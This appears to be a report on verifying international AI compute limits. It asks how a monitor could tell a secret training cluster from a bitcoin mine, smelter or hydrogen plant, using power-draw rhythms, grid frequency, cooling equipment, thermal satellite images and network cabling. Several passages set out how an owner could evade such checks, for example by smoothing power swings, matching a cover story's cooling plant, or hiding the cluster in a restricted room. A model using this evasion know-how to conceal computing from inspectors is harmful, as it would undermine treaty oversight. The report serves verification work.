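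Training is easiest to distinguish from bitcoin mining by its power use over hours. Miners can switch off within a minute or so, and many do when electricity costs more than the mining brings in. AI chips are much more expensive to leave idle. If our site's $3 billion of servers and networking lasted five years, each idle hour would waste about $68,000, or around $460 for every megawatt-hour left unused. Electricity usually costs a small fraction of that, so a supposed mine that ran through every price spike would deserve a closer look.

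But miners vary in how they respond to high prices. When the Texas grid operator studied its large customers, many of them miners, a handful cut their demand sharply when prices were high and another handful cut it by less than half. A state could also pause a secret AI cluster during the 300 most expensive hours of the year and lose only about 3% of the cluster's computing for the year. Shutting down when prices are high is therefore weak evidence that a site isn't training AI.

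Grid faults briefly lower the voltage across a region, and each site's response depends on its protective equipment. Many ordinary data centres switch to batteries and then to generators, where they typically stay off the grid for at least 20 to 30 minutes. Since January 2023, Texas has recorded 32 events in which large loads dropped by 100 megawatts or more. Cheerla reports that 28 of them involved cryptocurrency mining and none involved a traditional data centre.

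A supposed mine that switched to batteries during a voltage dip, as a bank's data centre does, would be odd. But a training cluster might drop out as a mine does, because AI training sites commonly have no battery backup for their computers and rely on checkpoints instead, according to NERC's white paper. A site's response can also vary. One Dominion site shed about a fifth of its load in one voltage dip and all of it in a milder one six weeks later.

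Regular swings in power demand don't always come from AI training. NERC's white paper describes a cryptocurrency mine whose demand oscillated by about 25 megawatts after a telecommunications failure disrupted its controls. In 2023, faulty power electronics at a data centre in the American Midwest disturbed the grid once a second, a frequency that AI training can also produce. A monitor would need to check whether the swings persisted for days, and whether they stopped and restarted as a training run does.

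### Where a monitor would have to measure

Ordinary metering would not show the rapid cycling. Choukse and colleagues say that utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A load cycling at 0.4 hertz completes 360 cycles in 15 minutes, and averaging hides them all. These readings would still show a miner's shutdowns, a furnace's batches and any long interruption to training.

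Detecting these swings requires a fast recorder at the site's grid connection or the substation that serves it. For wide-area grid monitoring, utilities already use phasor measurement units, which measure voltage and current 30 or 60 times a second. According to NASPI, these units are deployed mainly to detect oscillations of about 0.1 to 2 hertz. That range covers most of the swings caused by training, but not the faster fluctuations within each computing phase. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) examine recorders that capture the full electrical waveform, which can follow the faster changes but produce far more data than utilities can easily send and process.

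In July 2025 NERC wrote that few large loads had fast recorders. It has since called on transmission companies to install them at computing facilities, so an American inspector would be able to request more data over time. To get this data in another country, a monitor would need the government's agreement or a spy in the utility.

Even perfect measurements at the grid connection cannot always show why a site's demand fell. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified steady model. If demand falls by a fifth, the voltage and current at the connection are the same whether the owner disconnected a fifth of the equipment or left it all connected with a fifth less work. The moment of change can sometimes reveal which happened, because a change in workload passes through the power supplies and reaches the grid more slowly than a disconnection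 does. Otherwise the monitor needs data from inside the building.

A foreign monitor can measure a grid's frequency without consent. When demand falls suddenly, generators speed up slightly, and the change spreads across the whole connected network. *Measurement-Based Assessment of Decadal Inertia and Primary Frequency Response Trends* (2026) uses data from FNET/GridEye, a set of sensors on local distribution networks across North America that can track these changes. An embassy could run a similar sensor from a wall socket.

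A 67-megawatt swing may be too small to stand out in the frequency of a large grid. In July 2024, the sudden loss of about 1,500 megawatts of data centre load raised the frequency of the eastern North American grid from 60 to 60.053 hertz. At that ratio, a 67-megawatt swing would move it by about two thousandths of a hertz, and probably by less, because the grid's heavy spinning generators hardly change speed before the swing reverses. The frequency normally varies by several times that much. On the smaller Texas grid, the same swing might move the frequency by about a hundredth of a hertz.

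Long recordings could reveal a weak rhythm if it stayed regular, and resonance with the grid could amplify it. In 2019 a faulty steam turbine in Florida caused a 200-megawatt oscillation at 0.25 hertz, close to one of the eastern grid's natural frequencies, and swings as large as 50 megawatts appeared in New England. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) finds in simulation that AI loads can also set off wide-area oscillations, which grow when the loads fluctuate within a narrower range of frequencies.

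A sensor in the capital might detect an unexplained oscillation without showing whether it came from a power station, a steelworks or a computing cluster. To locate the source, a monitor would need sensors near the suspect site, and these would detect nothing if the site ran on its own generators with no connection to the grid.

### Smooth loads prove little

Swings in power draw during AI training can make lights flicker and, at certain frequencies, can fatigue the shafts of power station turbines, so utilities have started to limit them. Southern Company, which supplies much of the American South-East, allows no more than 10 megawatts of oscillation at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 hertz, and 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 hertz. *Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities* (2026) lists similar limits at other utilities, including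 a Duke Energy rule to minimise slow oscillations.

If a cluster of 100,000 H100s really swung by 66.7 megawatts, with equal time at the top and bottom, its main oscillation would have an amplitude of about 42 megawatts. An entirely lawful owner in Southern Company's area would have to remove roughly three-quarters of it. Choukse and colleagues describe three ways of doing so:

- Software can give the chips pointless calculations whenever their real work pauses. In the team's tests, this slowed the training by less than 5%, but it wasted energy.
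- Firmware on Nvidia's GB200 chips can hold each chip above a minimum power and limit how quickly its demand changes. With the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power, a simulation used 10.5% more energy.
- Batteries or capacitors in the racks can charge during the dips and discharge during the peaks, which wastes little energy but costs more to install.

Companies already use some of these methods. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a later system that combines a power cap, energy storage and deliberate power use at the end of a job. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a software method that Oracle runs on its existing machines, partly because it expects the smoothing built into some newer Nvidia racks to wear out in one to two years.

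Smoothing does not remove all variation in power draw. With chip firmware alone, each chip could still vary by about 20% of its rated power, or 14 megawatts across 100,000 H100s. Storage can remove much of the rest. However, Choukse and colleagues find that slow changes are harder to absorb than fast ones, and that covering the start or end of a whole run would take very large capacity. A monitor with a good recorder might therefore detect a faint rhythm, or a sharp drop after a failure. Battery cabinets at a bitcoin mine could also be a clue, since mining's flat load needs no smoothing, although a miner might have bought them to trade electricity.

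A state hiding a cluster would have good reason to smooth its power draw as much as possible. Scher and Thiergart think it is likely to be hard to tell from power use what chips are doing when their owner is a well-resourced state, though easier if inspectors get temporary access to the code. In *Are you secretly training AI?*, a theoretical study from 2024, Cankaya accepts that an owner might mask individual signs of training and bases the case for detection on combining them.

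A visible rhythm is much stronger evidence than a flat profile. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of secret clusters and 99% of real bitcoin mines show no visible rhythm. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a sign is if the site hides a cluster than if it is what it claims to be. A flat profile would have a ratio of 0.96, which should hardly change the monitor's mind. A regular rhythm would have a ratio of 5, which would be a good reason to ask for an inspection, but few owners of secret clusters would be careless enough to let one show.

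### Testing the cover story

The value of a smooth profile as evidence also depends on what the owner says the site is. Bitcoin mines and aluminium potlines draw power smoothly, so a smooth load cannot distinguish either from a smoothed training cluster. It would be strong evidence against a steelworks' claim to run a large arc furnace, because such a furnace works in hourly batches and its load swings irregularly. The owner could run a real furnace beside the cluster, but the site's total load would then have to be large enough for both.

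If the power drawn by a supposed aluminium potline fell almost to zero for four or five hours and returned to full load the same day, a monitor would have reason to doubt that it held molten metal. NERC's white paper shows a similar drop at a data centre, from 450 to 40 megawatts in 36 seconds, followed by about four hours near 7 megawatts. This check would not reveal a cluster whose owner avoided such interruptions.

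A claim that a site is an electrolyser plant is harder to test from its power use. Electrolysers commonly come in units of 5 to 10 megawatts, so a 150-megawatt plant might have 15 to 30 of them and could change its demand in steps as the owner turned units on and off. Some plants would run only when power was cheap, but one with a steady supply could legitimately run at full power all year. A monitor would have to know the plant's power contract before treating constant demand as suspicious.

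At a cloud data centre, the power profile may help to check what a declared hall of AI chips is doing. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says that inference does not produce the facility-wide swings that training does. Strong, regular swings would therefore contradict an owner's claim to be running only inference, but a flat profile would not confirm it, because a training run with smoothed power draw could look the same at the meter.

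## Do the cooling equipment and waste heat fit the cover story?

An owner can smooth a site's power draw, but nearly all the electricity a computing site uses still becomes heat that has to be removed. Chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy, and the light that carries data out through optical fibres takes away a negligible share. A bitcoin mine and an AI cluster that each draw 150 megawatts therefore each shed about 150 megawatts of heat, day and night. If the cooling stops, the machines overheat within minutes, so the size of the cooling plant limits how much computing a site can sustain. A monitor can often see that plant from above without anyone's permission.

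### Where the electricity ends up

Some factories store part of the energy they use in their product, so they give off less heat than they draw in electricity. An aluminium smelter passes current through cells of molten salt at about 960°C to separate the metal from its ore. By the usual textbook figures, a kilogram of aluminium takes 13 to 14 kilowatt-hours, of which a little over 6 go into the chemistry and heating the ingredients. A 150-megawatt smelter would lose only about 80 megawatts as heat, through the steel shells of the cells and in the exhaust gas. Much of the warm air rises through vents along the roof of a very long hall. Electrolysers store more, typically 70–80% of their electricity, in the hydrogen they make, so a 150-megawatt hydrogen plant would give off 30 to 45 megawatts of heat.

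A monitor can easily test a cover story that names a factory by comparing the site's cooling equipment with what the factory would need, but this doesn't help with a supposed bitcoin mine. A smelter has little use for a yard full of fans, and a supposed hydrogen plant with cooling for 150 megawatts would have three to five times the cooling it needed.

Heat from a computing site also leaves at a much lower temperature than heat from a smelter. Researchers at Arizona State University measured the air around four data centres near Phoenix, and Construction Dive reports that the cooling equipment blew out air 14 to 25 degrees Fahrenheit (8 to 14°C) warmer than the surrounding air. To remove 150 megawatts of heat by warming air 11°C, fans would have to move about 11,000 cubic metres of air a second, enough to fill four Olympic swimming pools. An owner could put the fans behind walls, but the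 building would still need thousands of square metres of openings for the air to enter and leave.

### Estimating power from fans

Epoch AI's analysts use this link between power and cooling to estimate the size of data centres. They first identify the type of cooling equipment. A chiller is a refrigerating machine, and the air-cooled kind looks like a box with many small fans on top. A cooling tower evaporates water and has a few much larger fans. The analysts then count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter and each unit's floor area. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to convert these measurements into cooling capacity. The analysts divide that capacity by an allowance for the heat from power supplies and lighting to get the IT power. The method requires images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

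One of the buildings at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From the fans, the model estimates a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion. The model's estimate of the equipment's capacity was therefore within about 1% of the figure derived from the permit.

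It was much less informative about the load. In Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, each of the site's three working buildings has an estimated IT power of 79 megawatts. Even with a generous allowance for other sources of heat, the seven towers could serve more than twice that. Google probably wants spare towers and a margin for hot, humid days, when evaporation works less well. Our 150-megawatt site could in principle run on five such towers, but with Google's margin it would have ten or eleven. An honest site that used only 70 megawatts and had the same margin could also have five towers, so finding five would not prove that the owner was lying.

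Epoch AI warns that the true capacity could be from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. An earlier version of the method, which 404 Media quoted, attributed this range to fan speed, which can't be measured from a still picture. The errors have been smaller where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as one calculated from a known number of chips. In those cases, the model gave between 77% and 118% of the other figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model using those same figures, so the method may do worse at an unfamiliar site, especially one whose owner wants to mislead.

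Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error than misjudging the fan speed. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the result was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which remove far less heat for the same fan area. At xAI's Colossus 1, which has both towers and chillers, the Federation of American Scientists reports estimates ranging from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

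All these figures are in megawatts. To convert them to computing power, a monitor still has to guess which chip is in use. That adds a factor of three in uncertainty, the difference in computing power per watt between Huawei's Ascend and Google's newest processors.

### What stands outside each kind of site

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it is hard to hide the massive chillers that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating. That is a strong argument against hiding a cluster in a warehouse. But an owner does not have to hide the cooling if the claimed business would need something similar. The table below is a judgement based on ordinary engineering practice, and real sites vary.

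| Site | How heat leaves the machines | What an image from above would show |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled bitcoin mine | Fans pull outside air through the machines once and blow it out | Rows of narrow sheds or containers with slatted walls; usually no chillers |
| Liquid-cooled bitcoin mine | Water or oil carries heat to radiators outside | Banks of dry coolers (large radiators with fans) or cooling towers; few chillers |
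| Conventional cloud hall | Chilled air circulates indoors | Chillers or cooling towers, with spare units |
| Liquid-cooled AI hall | Water runs through metal plates on the chips, and air removes the rest | Dry coolers, chillers or towers, packed closely for the size of the building |

An air-cooled mine is the hardest of these for an AI cluster to imitate. Mining machines tolerate warm, dusty air, and their owners spend as little as possible on the building. The newest AI racks are too dense for air cooling. Uptime Institute explains that designers pack chips together so they can exchange data quickly, and that Nvidia's rack-scale systems connect dozens of them with copper links. An owner could put older, air-cooled AI servers in slatted sheds, but would have to filter and probably cool the air, and keep the racks close enough together for their network.

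A liquid-cooled mine is a much better match for an AI hall. Liquid cooling changes the equipment next to the chip more than the equipment outside. According to *Planning Waste-to-Energy-Coupled AI Data Centers Through Grade-Matched Cooling and Corridor Screening* (2026), many sites with liquid cooling still use chillers, cooling towers or dry coolers to get rid of the heat. The newest AI systems can also be cooled with fairly warm water, so in a cool climate an AI hall may need only dry coolers, as a liquid-cooled mine does, and the two yards could look the same from above.

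Spare cooling capacity might distinguish an AI site from a mine. A miner can slow the machines down on the hottest afternoons and lose a little income, but the owner of $3 billion worth of AI equipment has good reason to buy extra coolers and backup power for the pumps. It would be odd for a mine to have far more cooling than it would need when drawing all the power its line can supply, though a miner planning to expand might have it too.

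Water bills are another check on sites that use cooling towers. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules, so a site that shed all of its 150 megawatts this way would use around 5,300 cubic metres a day, or two Olympic pools. An air-cooled mine or a site with dry coolers would use very little. If the water company's records are unavailable, analysts can estimate water use from the type of cooling they see, but not very accurately. *A Methodology to Estimate Water Demand for Thermal Power Plants* tested this on 200 American power plants with free satellite images. The method's precision was 90% for identifying the cooling technology but only 69% for estimating water demand.

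An owner could also sell the heat, which would reduce the number of fans running outside. AI servers suit this better than ordinary ones. *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal* (2026) assumes that an operator could recover 89% of the waste heat from servers with eight AI chips, against 46% from servers without them, and would use heat pumps to raise its temperature. But a town's heating network needs far less heat in summer, so the site would still need most of its own cooling, and the heating company would have a meter and a contract. (Heat sent into the sea or out through tunnels raises different problems, which depend on the depth of the water and the ground.)

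### Measuring heat from orbit

Thermal satellites measure the infrared light that warm surfaces give off. The United States' Landsat satellites have done this for decades, and their data is free. Friedland (2025) outlined the QTS Atlanta 1 data centre on Landsat images from early 2022. But Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 metres wide, so even a large data hall covers only a handful of them, each blending roof, car park and cooling plant. Landsat's two satellites together pass over a given place only about once every eight days.

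Coarse images can also mislead. In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) used NASA data with 500-metre pixels and reported that the land around thousands of data centres warmed by an average of 2°C after the centres began operating. If waste heat caused this warming, a monitor could use free data to find running data centres. In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, Judge (2026) argues that concrete roofs and car parks alone would account for the warming. Most of the sites in the study used only 10 to 20 megawatts and would have powered up gradually, which doesn't fit an abrupt rise in temperature.

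The blogger Andy Masley calculates that if a 100-megawatt site delivered all of its heat to the ground within 1.6 kilometres, it would add about 12.5 watts per square metre. Keeping that ground 1.5°C warmer would take at least 15 watts per square metre. Most of the heat actually rises and blows away, and Masley estimates that the ground would warm by only 0.02 to 0.05°C. But replacing grass with a surface 20°C warmer over a tenth of a pixel raises the pixel's average temperature by 2°C. He cannot explain why the rise comes when a site opens rather than during construction. His main point, that the change of surface matters far more than the waste heat, still looks right. A monitor using this method would therefore flag new supermarkets as well as new data centres.

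SatVu, a British company, sells thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels. About 800 of them fit into one Landsat pixel, which is enough to separate a row of coolers from the roof next to it. Teague and colleagues note that its HotSat-2 satellite records mid-wave infrared, at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometres, while most temperature-mapping satellites use wavelengths around 11 and 12. Shorter wavelengths let a small telescope see finer detail and make temperature differences stand out more. By the standard radiation formula, warming a surface from 27°C to 37°C increases its emission at 4 micrometres by nearly half, but at 10 micrometres by only about a sixth.

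The drawback of imaging at 4 micrometres is that, on a bright day, reflected sunlight can be about as strong as the heat radiation a surface emits. The World Meteorological Organization's database entry *Satellite* lists HotSat-2 in a 512-kilometre orbit that crosses the equator at local noon. The satellite therefore passes over near midday, when sunlight is strongest and roofs are hot, and again near midnight. The midnight images should be much better for judging waste heat.

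SatVu's best-known image of a computing site shows a bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* gives the mine's power use as 700 megawatts, nearly five times that of our site. SatVu's December announcement (SatVu, 2025) describes separate heat signatures from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, which show which parts of the site are active. The company says the image shows activity in near real time.

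The picture was at least two years old. It came from SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, before the satellite's camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. The European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1* gives the satellite's working life as June to December 2023. SatVu's announcement gives no temperatures or meter readings to compare with the image. It is reasonable to accept that hot and cold coolers look different at 3.5-metre resolution, but it is unclear how accurately anyone could estimate megawatts from such a picture. The Federation of American Scientists expects the images to show useful detail at data centres, but leaves testing them to future research.

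SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* also overstates its coverage when it advertises round-the-clock oversight "regardless of weather". Clouds are largely opaque in the thermal infrared, as eoPortal's *Thermal Imaging* explains, so a site in a cloudy region could go unseen for weeks. The growing number of satellites will help. HotSat-2 went up on 30 March 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported the first images from a third satellite in December. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* (2026) describes plans for ten satellites and up to 20 passes a day.

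### From a warm picture to megawatts

The best independent work on this problem comes from the search for nuclear weapons programmes. Savannah River National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed a way to calculate the heat output of cooling towers with fans because, according to its report, "suspected proliferators" use them widely. The analyst estimates the temperature of the air leaving the tower from a thermal image, then uses a numerical model of the tower to calculate the heat passing through it.

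Both steps are difficult. Hot air hardly shows up in a thermal image, so the analyst has to infer its temperature from the fan blades, motors and supports that it warms. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (2009) explains that the signal also depends on the tower's materials and internal shape, and that it has to pass through a plume of water vapour. Most of the plume's heat is in the vapour, so a tower can shed a great deal of heat while its exhaust is only slightly warm. Even with the exact temperature, the analyst would still need to know the airflow, which depends on fan speed.

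Tests at known plants are fairly encouraging. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies*, a report on a nuclear power station in Georgia, found that the infrared temperature of the plume fell visibly as one reactor shut down, by about as much as the energy balance predicted. Estimates of the plume's volume from video cameras were worse, usually 20–30% above the simulated volume and in one case double it. *Assessment of mechanical draft cooling tower thermal emissions* (Sobecki, 2023) did better with ordinary images of plumes, estimating a tower's power with an average error of 6–12%, depending on the weather data.

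The Savannah River researchers had advantages a foreign monitor would lack, such as knowledge of the towers and the operators' own readings. A large reactor's tower also sheds more than ten times as much heat as our whole site. Dry coolers give off no plume, so methods that rely on a plume would not work on them. For a suspect site, I would trust a thermal image to tell a quarter load from a full one, but not to tell 100 megawatts from 130.

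Closer observation helps. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data centre starts operating and to identify its equipment. Air temperature readings from outside the fence can also be useful. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes its Phoenix study as the first to measure air temperatures directly upwind and downwind of data centres. The air in neighbourhoods a third of a mile away was 1.3 to 4 degrees Fahrenheit (0.7 to 2.2°C) warmer. An embassy employee could take such readings from a car if the host government allowed them to drive there.

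### Heat without a purpose

In May 2021 police in the West Midlands of England raided an industrial unit in Sandwell that they believed was a cannabis farm. People had been visiting at odd hours, wiring and ventilation ducts were visible, and a police drone had detected considerable heat. Inside, officers found about 100 machines mining bitcoin with stolen electricity.

The police correctly inferred that somebody was using far more power than the building should have needed, but they mistook its purpose because grow lamps and mining machines both turn electricity into warm air. A monitor looking at our supposed bitcoin mine would face a harder version of the same problem. SatVu used a picture of a mine to advertise what it could tell investors about data centres, and nothing in that picture would distinguish mining machines from AI servers behind the same coolers.

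Heat is much better evidence against an owner who claims that a site is idle, unfinished or only partly full. A closed factory with warm coolers at midnight needs an explanation, and so does a mine with a declared load of 50 megawatts that is running three times as many coolers as that load requires. Thermal images could also show whether one hall on a mixed site works differently from its neighbours, such as by staying hot when the others shut down.

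The same images could help a monitor check, without the electricity company's records, whether a supposed mine shuts down when electricity is expensive. They would show a shutdown of several hours, but not the fast power swings of a training run, because the water in a cooling system takes minutes to warm up or cool down. However, prices often peak in the early evening, and HotSat-2 passes over at around noon and midnight. Until satellites pass at other hours, a monitor would need a drone, a sensor near the site, or the meter readings for this comparison.

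## Can the network that joins the chips be hidden?

A monitor cannot tell from the cooling plant whether the machines behind it are mining bitcoin or training a model. The network between the machines would show which, because only training requires them to work together. The network is nearly the hardest part of a training cluster to hide from an inspector in the hall, but it may well be the easiest part to hide from observers on the road or satellites.

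### Why training needs a fast network

At each step of training, chips pool their gradients, which are proposed corrections to all the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Usually many groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model, and the groups average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. For the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, Scher and Thiergart calculate that each group of 128 chips had to send and receive about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, an average of about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.

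Suppose our 150-megawatt "bitcoin mine" were training a trillion-parameter model, with one copy on each rack of 72 chips. At two bytes per parameter, each rack would have to send 2 terabytes and receive another 2 at every step. The time this takes depends on which network carries the data. NVIDIA's (2025) reference design for GB200 racks gives each rack 72 back-end ports of 400 gigabits a second, or 3.6 terabytes a second in total. Cisco, in a design for the newer GB300 racks that it updated in August 2026, doubles the back-end speed and provides a front-end network of about 44 gigabits a second per chip.

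Serving a finished model to users takes far less network bandwidth than training one. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a 72-chip group running a 671-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 megabytes a second.

| Link from one rack | Speed | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 back-end network | 7.2 TB/s | 0.3 seconds |
| GB200 back-end network | 3.6 TB/s | 0.6 seconds |
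| GB300 front-end network | 0.4 TB/s | 5 seconds |
| A link just fast enough to serve users | 1.4 MB/s | 16 days |

These are rough, best-case times. Links rarely run at full speed, and the methods used in practice to average gradients send more data than this minimum. The figure for serving users is even rougher, because it allows only two bytes for each token (a word or part of a word). *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) allows about 250 bytes, because a chat service wraps each token it streams in a lot of formatting. That gives 96 megabytes a second for 256 H100s, or about 27 megabytes a second for 72. Training with a ten-second step would still need several thousand times more.

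The third row of the table is a problem for monitors because a front-end network may be fast enough for some training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin treat ten seconds as a reasonable training step. If the exchange took five seconds over a front-end network, each step would take 50% longer if the chips had to wait, and much less than that if they could keep computing. A simulation in *RAPID-LLM* (2025) also suggests that training can tolerate a slower network. Halving the bandwidth between servers did not slow training of the largest Llama 3 model on up to 2,048 chips, but slowed it by 1.64 times on 4,096. A monitor who found AI chips without a back-end network could therefore rule out efficient training on a very large scale, but not all training.

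### Switches, cables and repairs

Teague and colleagues' example network for 8,192 chips is fairly lean, with 256 leaf switches and 36 spine switches. Cisco's network for 9,216 newer chips has 512 leaf switches, 384 spine switches and a third layer of 144 "super-spine" switches above them. It also needs about 55,000 optical transceivers and as many fibre cables, six of each per chip. Cisco's design uses more than three times as many switches per chip, partly because the newer chips have faster links and Cisco duplicates the whole network in case part of it fails. An inspector who counted switches could therefore only roughly estimate how many chips they served.

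NVIDIA plans for 1.2 megawatts per eight racks, so the 107 to 125 megawatts our site has left for computing would supply about 51,000 to 60,000 chips. A network for that many chips, scaled up from Cisco's design, would need roughly 6,000 switches and more than 300,000 transceivers.

Cable lengths also affect the building's layout. Copper links reach only a few metres, and cheap optical links, which use wide-cored fibre, reach about 50 to 100 metres. An owner who used only these would have to put the racks in one hall or a few adjoining ones, whereas a miner can spread sheds across a field.

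But this constraint is weakening. Cisco's design uses narrow-cored "single-mode" fibre for the back-end network, and Cankaya says the whole industry is moving that way. By the usual industry standard, the type of transceiver Cisco specifies works over 500 metres, so an owner could spread a cluster across several buildings at some extra cost in fibre. A monitor should treat a dense layout as a sign of training but shouldn't rule out training because a layout is scattered.

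The other burden is repairs. Meta had about one interruption every three hours on 16,384 H100s. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, 75,000 H100s, about as many as our site could power, would have one every 40 minutes. Software can restart a run after many of these without anyone repairing a machine. But Teague and colleagues regard optical failures as arguably the worst reliability problem, and those often need hands-on repair, so the site would need skilled staff on every shift.

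From the road, the technicians who maintain the network would look like any other people driving to work. A cryptocurrency mine drawing the same power would also employ technicians, because it would have about 40,000 machines whose fans and circuit boards fail. A former employee could describe how the site's technicians differed from a mine's in their skills and spare parts, and a supplier's records might list the parts, but satellite images would show neither.

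### What can be seen from outside

Little of the network can be detected from outside the building. Its cables run through ceiling trays or, between halls, through ordinary buried cable ducts. Light in a fibre gives off no radio signal worth measuring. The copper links inside the racks emit some radio noise, but metal racks and walls weaken it, and the servers and power supplies produce plenty of their own. The exchange of gradients causes the rhythm in electricity use, but an owner can smooth that out without changing the network.

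The site's outside connection is not much help in detecting training either. For a cluster of its GB200 racks, NVIDIA recommends at least two outside links of 100 gigabits a second. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or around 30 terabytes at two bytes each. Two such links could bring that in within 20 minutes, or a courier could bring it on hard drives. The finished trillion-parameter model would fill 2 terabytes, so it could leave the same way. An intelligence service tapping the fibre might see almost no traffic for months while the cluster trained.

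A busy data centre that serves users has far more outside traffic than one that only trains. Cankaya estimates that one serving users with 200,000 chips sends about 600 gigabits a second, with each 256-chip unit sending less than one gigabit a second. Outside traffic therefore cannot expose a training cluster disguised as a mine, though a lack of it might cast doubt on an owner's claim to run a popular online service.

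Spies could do better by getting into the site's computers, since the software that manages the switches lists everything connected to them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements and found that only two include hacking and signals intelligence among the ways to find hidden chips. One reason may be that states prefer not to write such methods into treaties.

### What an inspector would find

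Cryptocurrency mines and industrial plants need far less networking inside the building than AI training does. A mining machine needs perhaps a few hundred bytes a second. Forty thousand of them would together use around 10 megabytes a second, so a miner can run one thin copper cable to each machine and link the sheds with ordinary office switches. A smelter or hydrogen plant needs a control network for its sensors and valves, but no fast links.

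A GB300 rack in Cisco's design has 144 back-end fibres coming out of it, besides those of the front-end network. NVIDIA puts all the network ports of its GB200 racks on the front, facing the aisle where staff walk. An inspector could notice thousands of bright cables leading to racks full of switches without opening anything or seeing what any chip was doing. Fast storage servers, which hold the training data and checkpoints, would be just as out of place.

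Anyone inspecting a supposed mine would recognize the AI servers before looking at the cables. The network matters more if the owner has an excuse for the servers. The owner might claim to be mining a cryptocurrency that can be mined on graphics chips, or to be storing the servers for resale. Neither business needs chips that can exchange terabytes a second, and an owner would have no reason to buy hundreds of thousands of transceivers for servers in storage.

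The network is also hard to remove quickly. If 100 workers each disconnected and packed one cable a minute, 300,000 cables would take 50 hours of nonstop work. An inspector who arrived at a day's notice would find much of the network still in place, and the owner would have to move the servers too. Several weeks of negotiation over access could give the owner enough time to remove everything.

Host governments often bar inspectors from particular rooms to protect secrets. The network could still help, because a thick bundle of fibre entering a closed room has to connect to something. But a careful owner would keep the whole cluster inside the room, leaving inspectors with only an unexplained room and its power supply. These would justify more questions but would not prove that the room holds chips. The network is therefore close to decisive evidence only if the agreement lets inspectors walk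 through the halls.

### Telling a training network from an inference network

A cloud firm has a good explanation for AI chips, and often for the network that joins them. But if the owner has declared a hall of ordinary servers, a back-end network is nearly as incriminating as it would be in a mine, since websites and databases use only the front-end network. A hall declared for AI inference only is a harder case.

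Inference needs fast links among far fewer chips than training does. Scher and Thiergart estimate that about ten chips could hold some of the best models of 2024, and that groups of around 128 run them more efficiently. Cankaya cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which spread one of its models over as many as 18 servers, or 144 chips. A hall built only for inference could therefore consist of groups of one or two racks, with slow links between the groups. Cisco's design uses the super-spine layer only in clusters that will grow beyond 4,608 chips. An inspector who found that layer could say that the owner had paid to make the whole hall work as one machine.

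A full network would prove the hall was capable of large-scale training, but not that the owner had used it that way. Cloud firms buy full networks so that they can rent the same hall to customers who train models and to customers who don't, and Cisco sells its design for that kind of sharing, so an honest firm and a cheat could have identical cables. The absence of fast links between islands is much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the owner says about the jobs.

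Inference may also come to need bigger networks. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) argues that the limited reach of copper is holding back the stage of inference that processes a user's prompt. The paper proposes optical links to join more than 1,152 chips into one group at speeds now found only inside a rack. If firms build such groups, inspectors will find large, very fast networks in halls used only for inference.

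Traffic records could help somewhat where cables do not. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports measurements of the traffic through a Japanese cluster's switches while language-model jobs ran. At one point, traffic between servers and one set of leaf switches swung between 255 and 627 gigabytes a second within a few seconds. However, the switches counted all traffic together, so the operators couldn't assign it to particular jobs, and readings taken once a minute hid the short bursts that training produces. Checking what the jobs were is a separate task that belongs with the monitoring of declared cloud data centres.

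### Removing or capping the back-end network

Because a finished hall can do both kinds of work, several proposals would limit the speed of links between its chips. Five of the eight agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such limits, and seven include on-site inspectors, who would be needed to check the limits.

The simplest rule would forbid back-end networks, and an inspector could check compliance by looking. That would not be enough by itself, because the front-end network could carry much of the traffic instead, as the five-second figure in the table shows. A useful rule would have to cap the speed of every link that leaves a group of chips.

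In an example they call illustrative, Scher and Thiergart would let groups of 128 chips keep their fast internal links but cap traffic between groups at 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second. They start from the 131 gigabytes a second that Llama 3 needed and assume that a cheat could use known methods of training over slow links to cut this 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes a second. The cap is about a hundredth of that, so it would make the cheat's training roughly 100 times slower. They estimate that serving users from the same 128 chips would take about 85 kilobytes a second, which fits within the cap.

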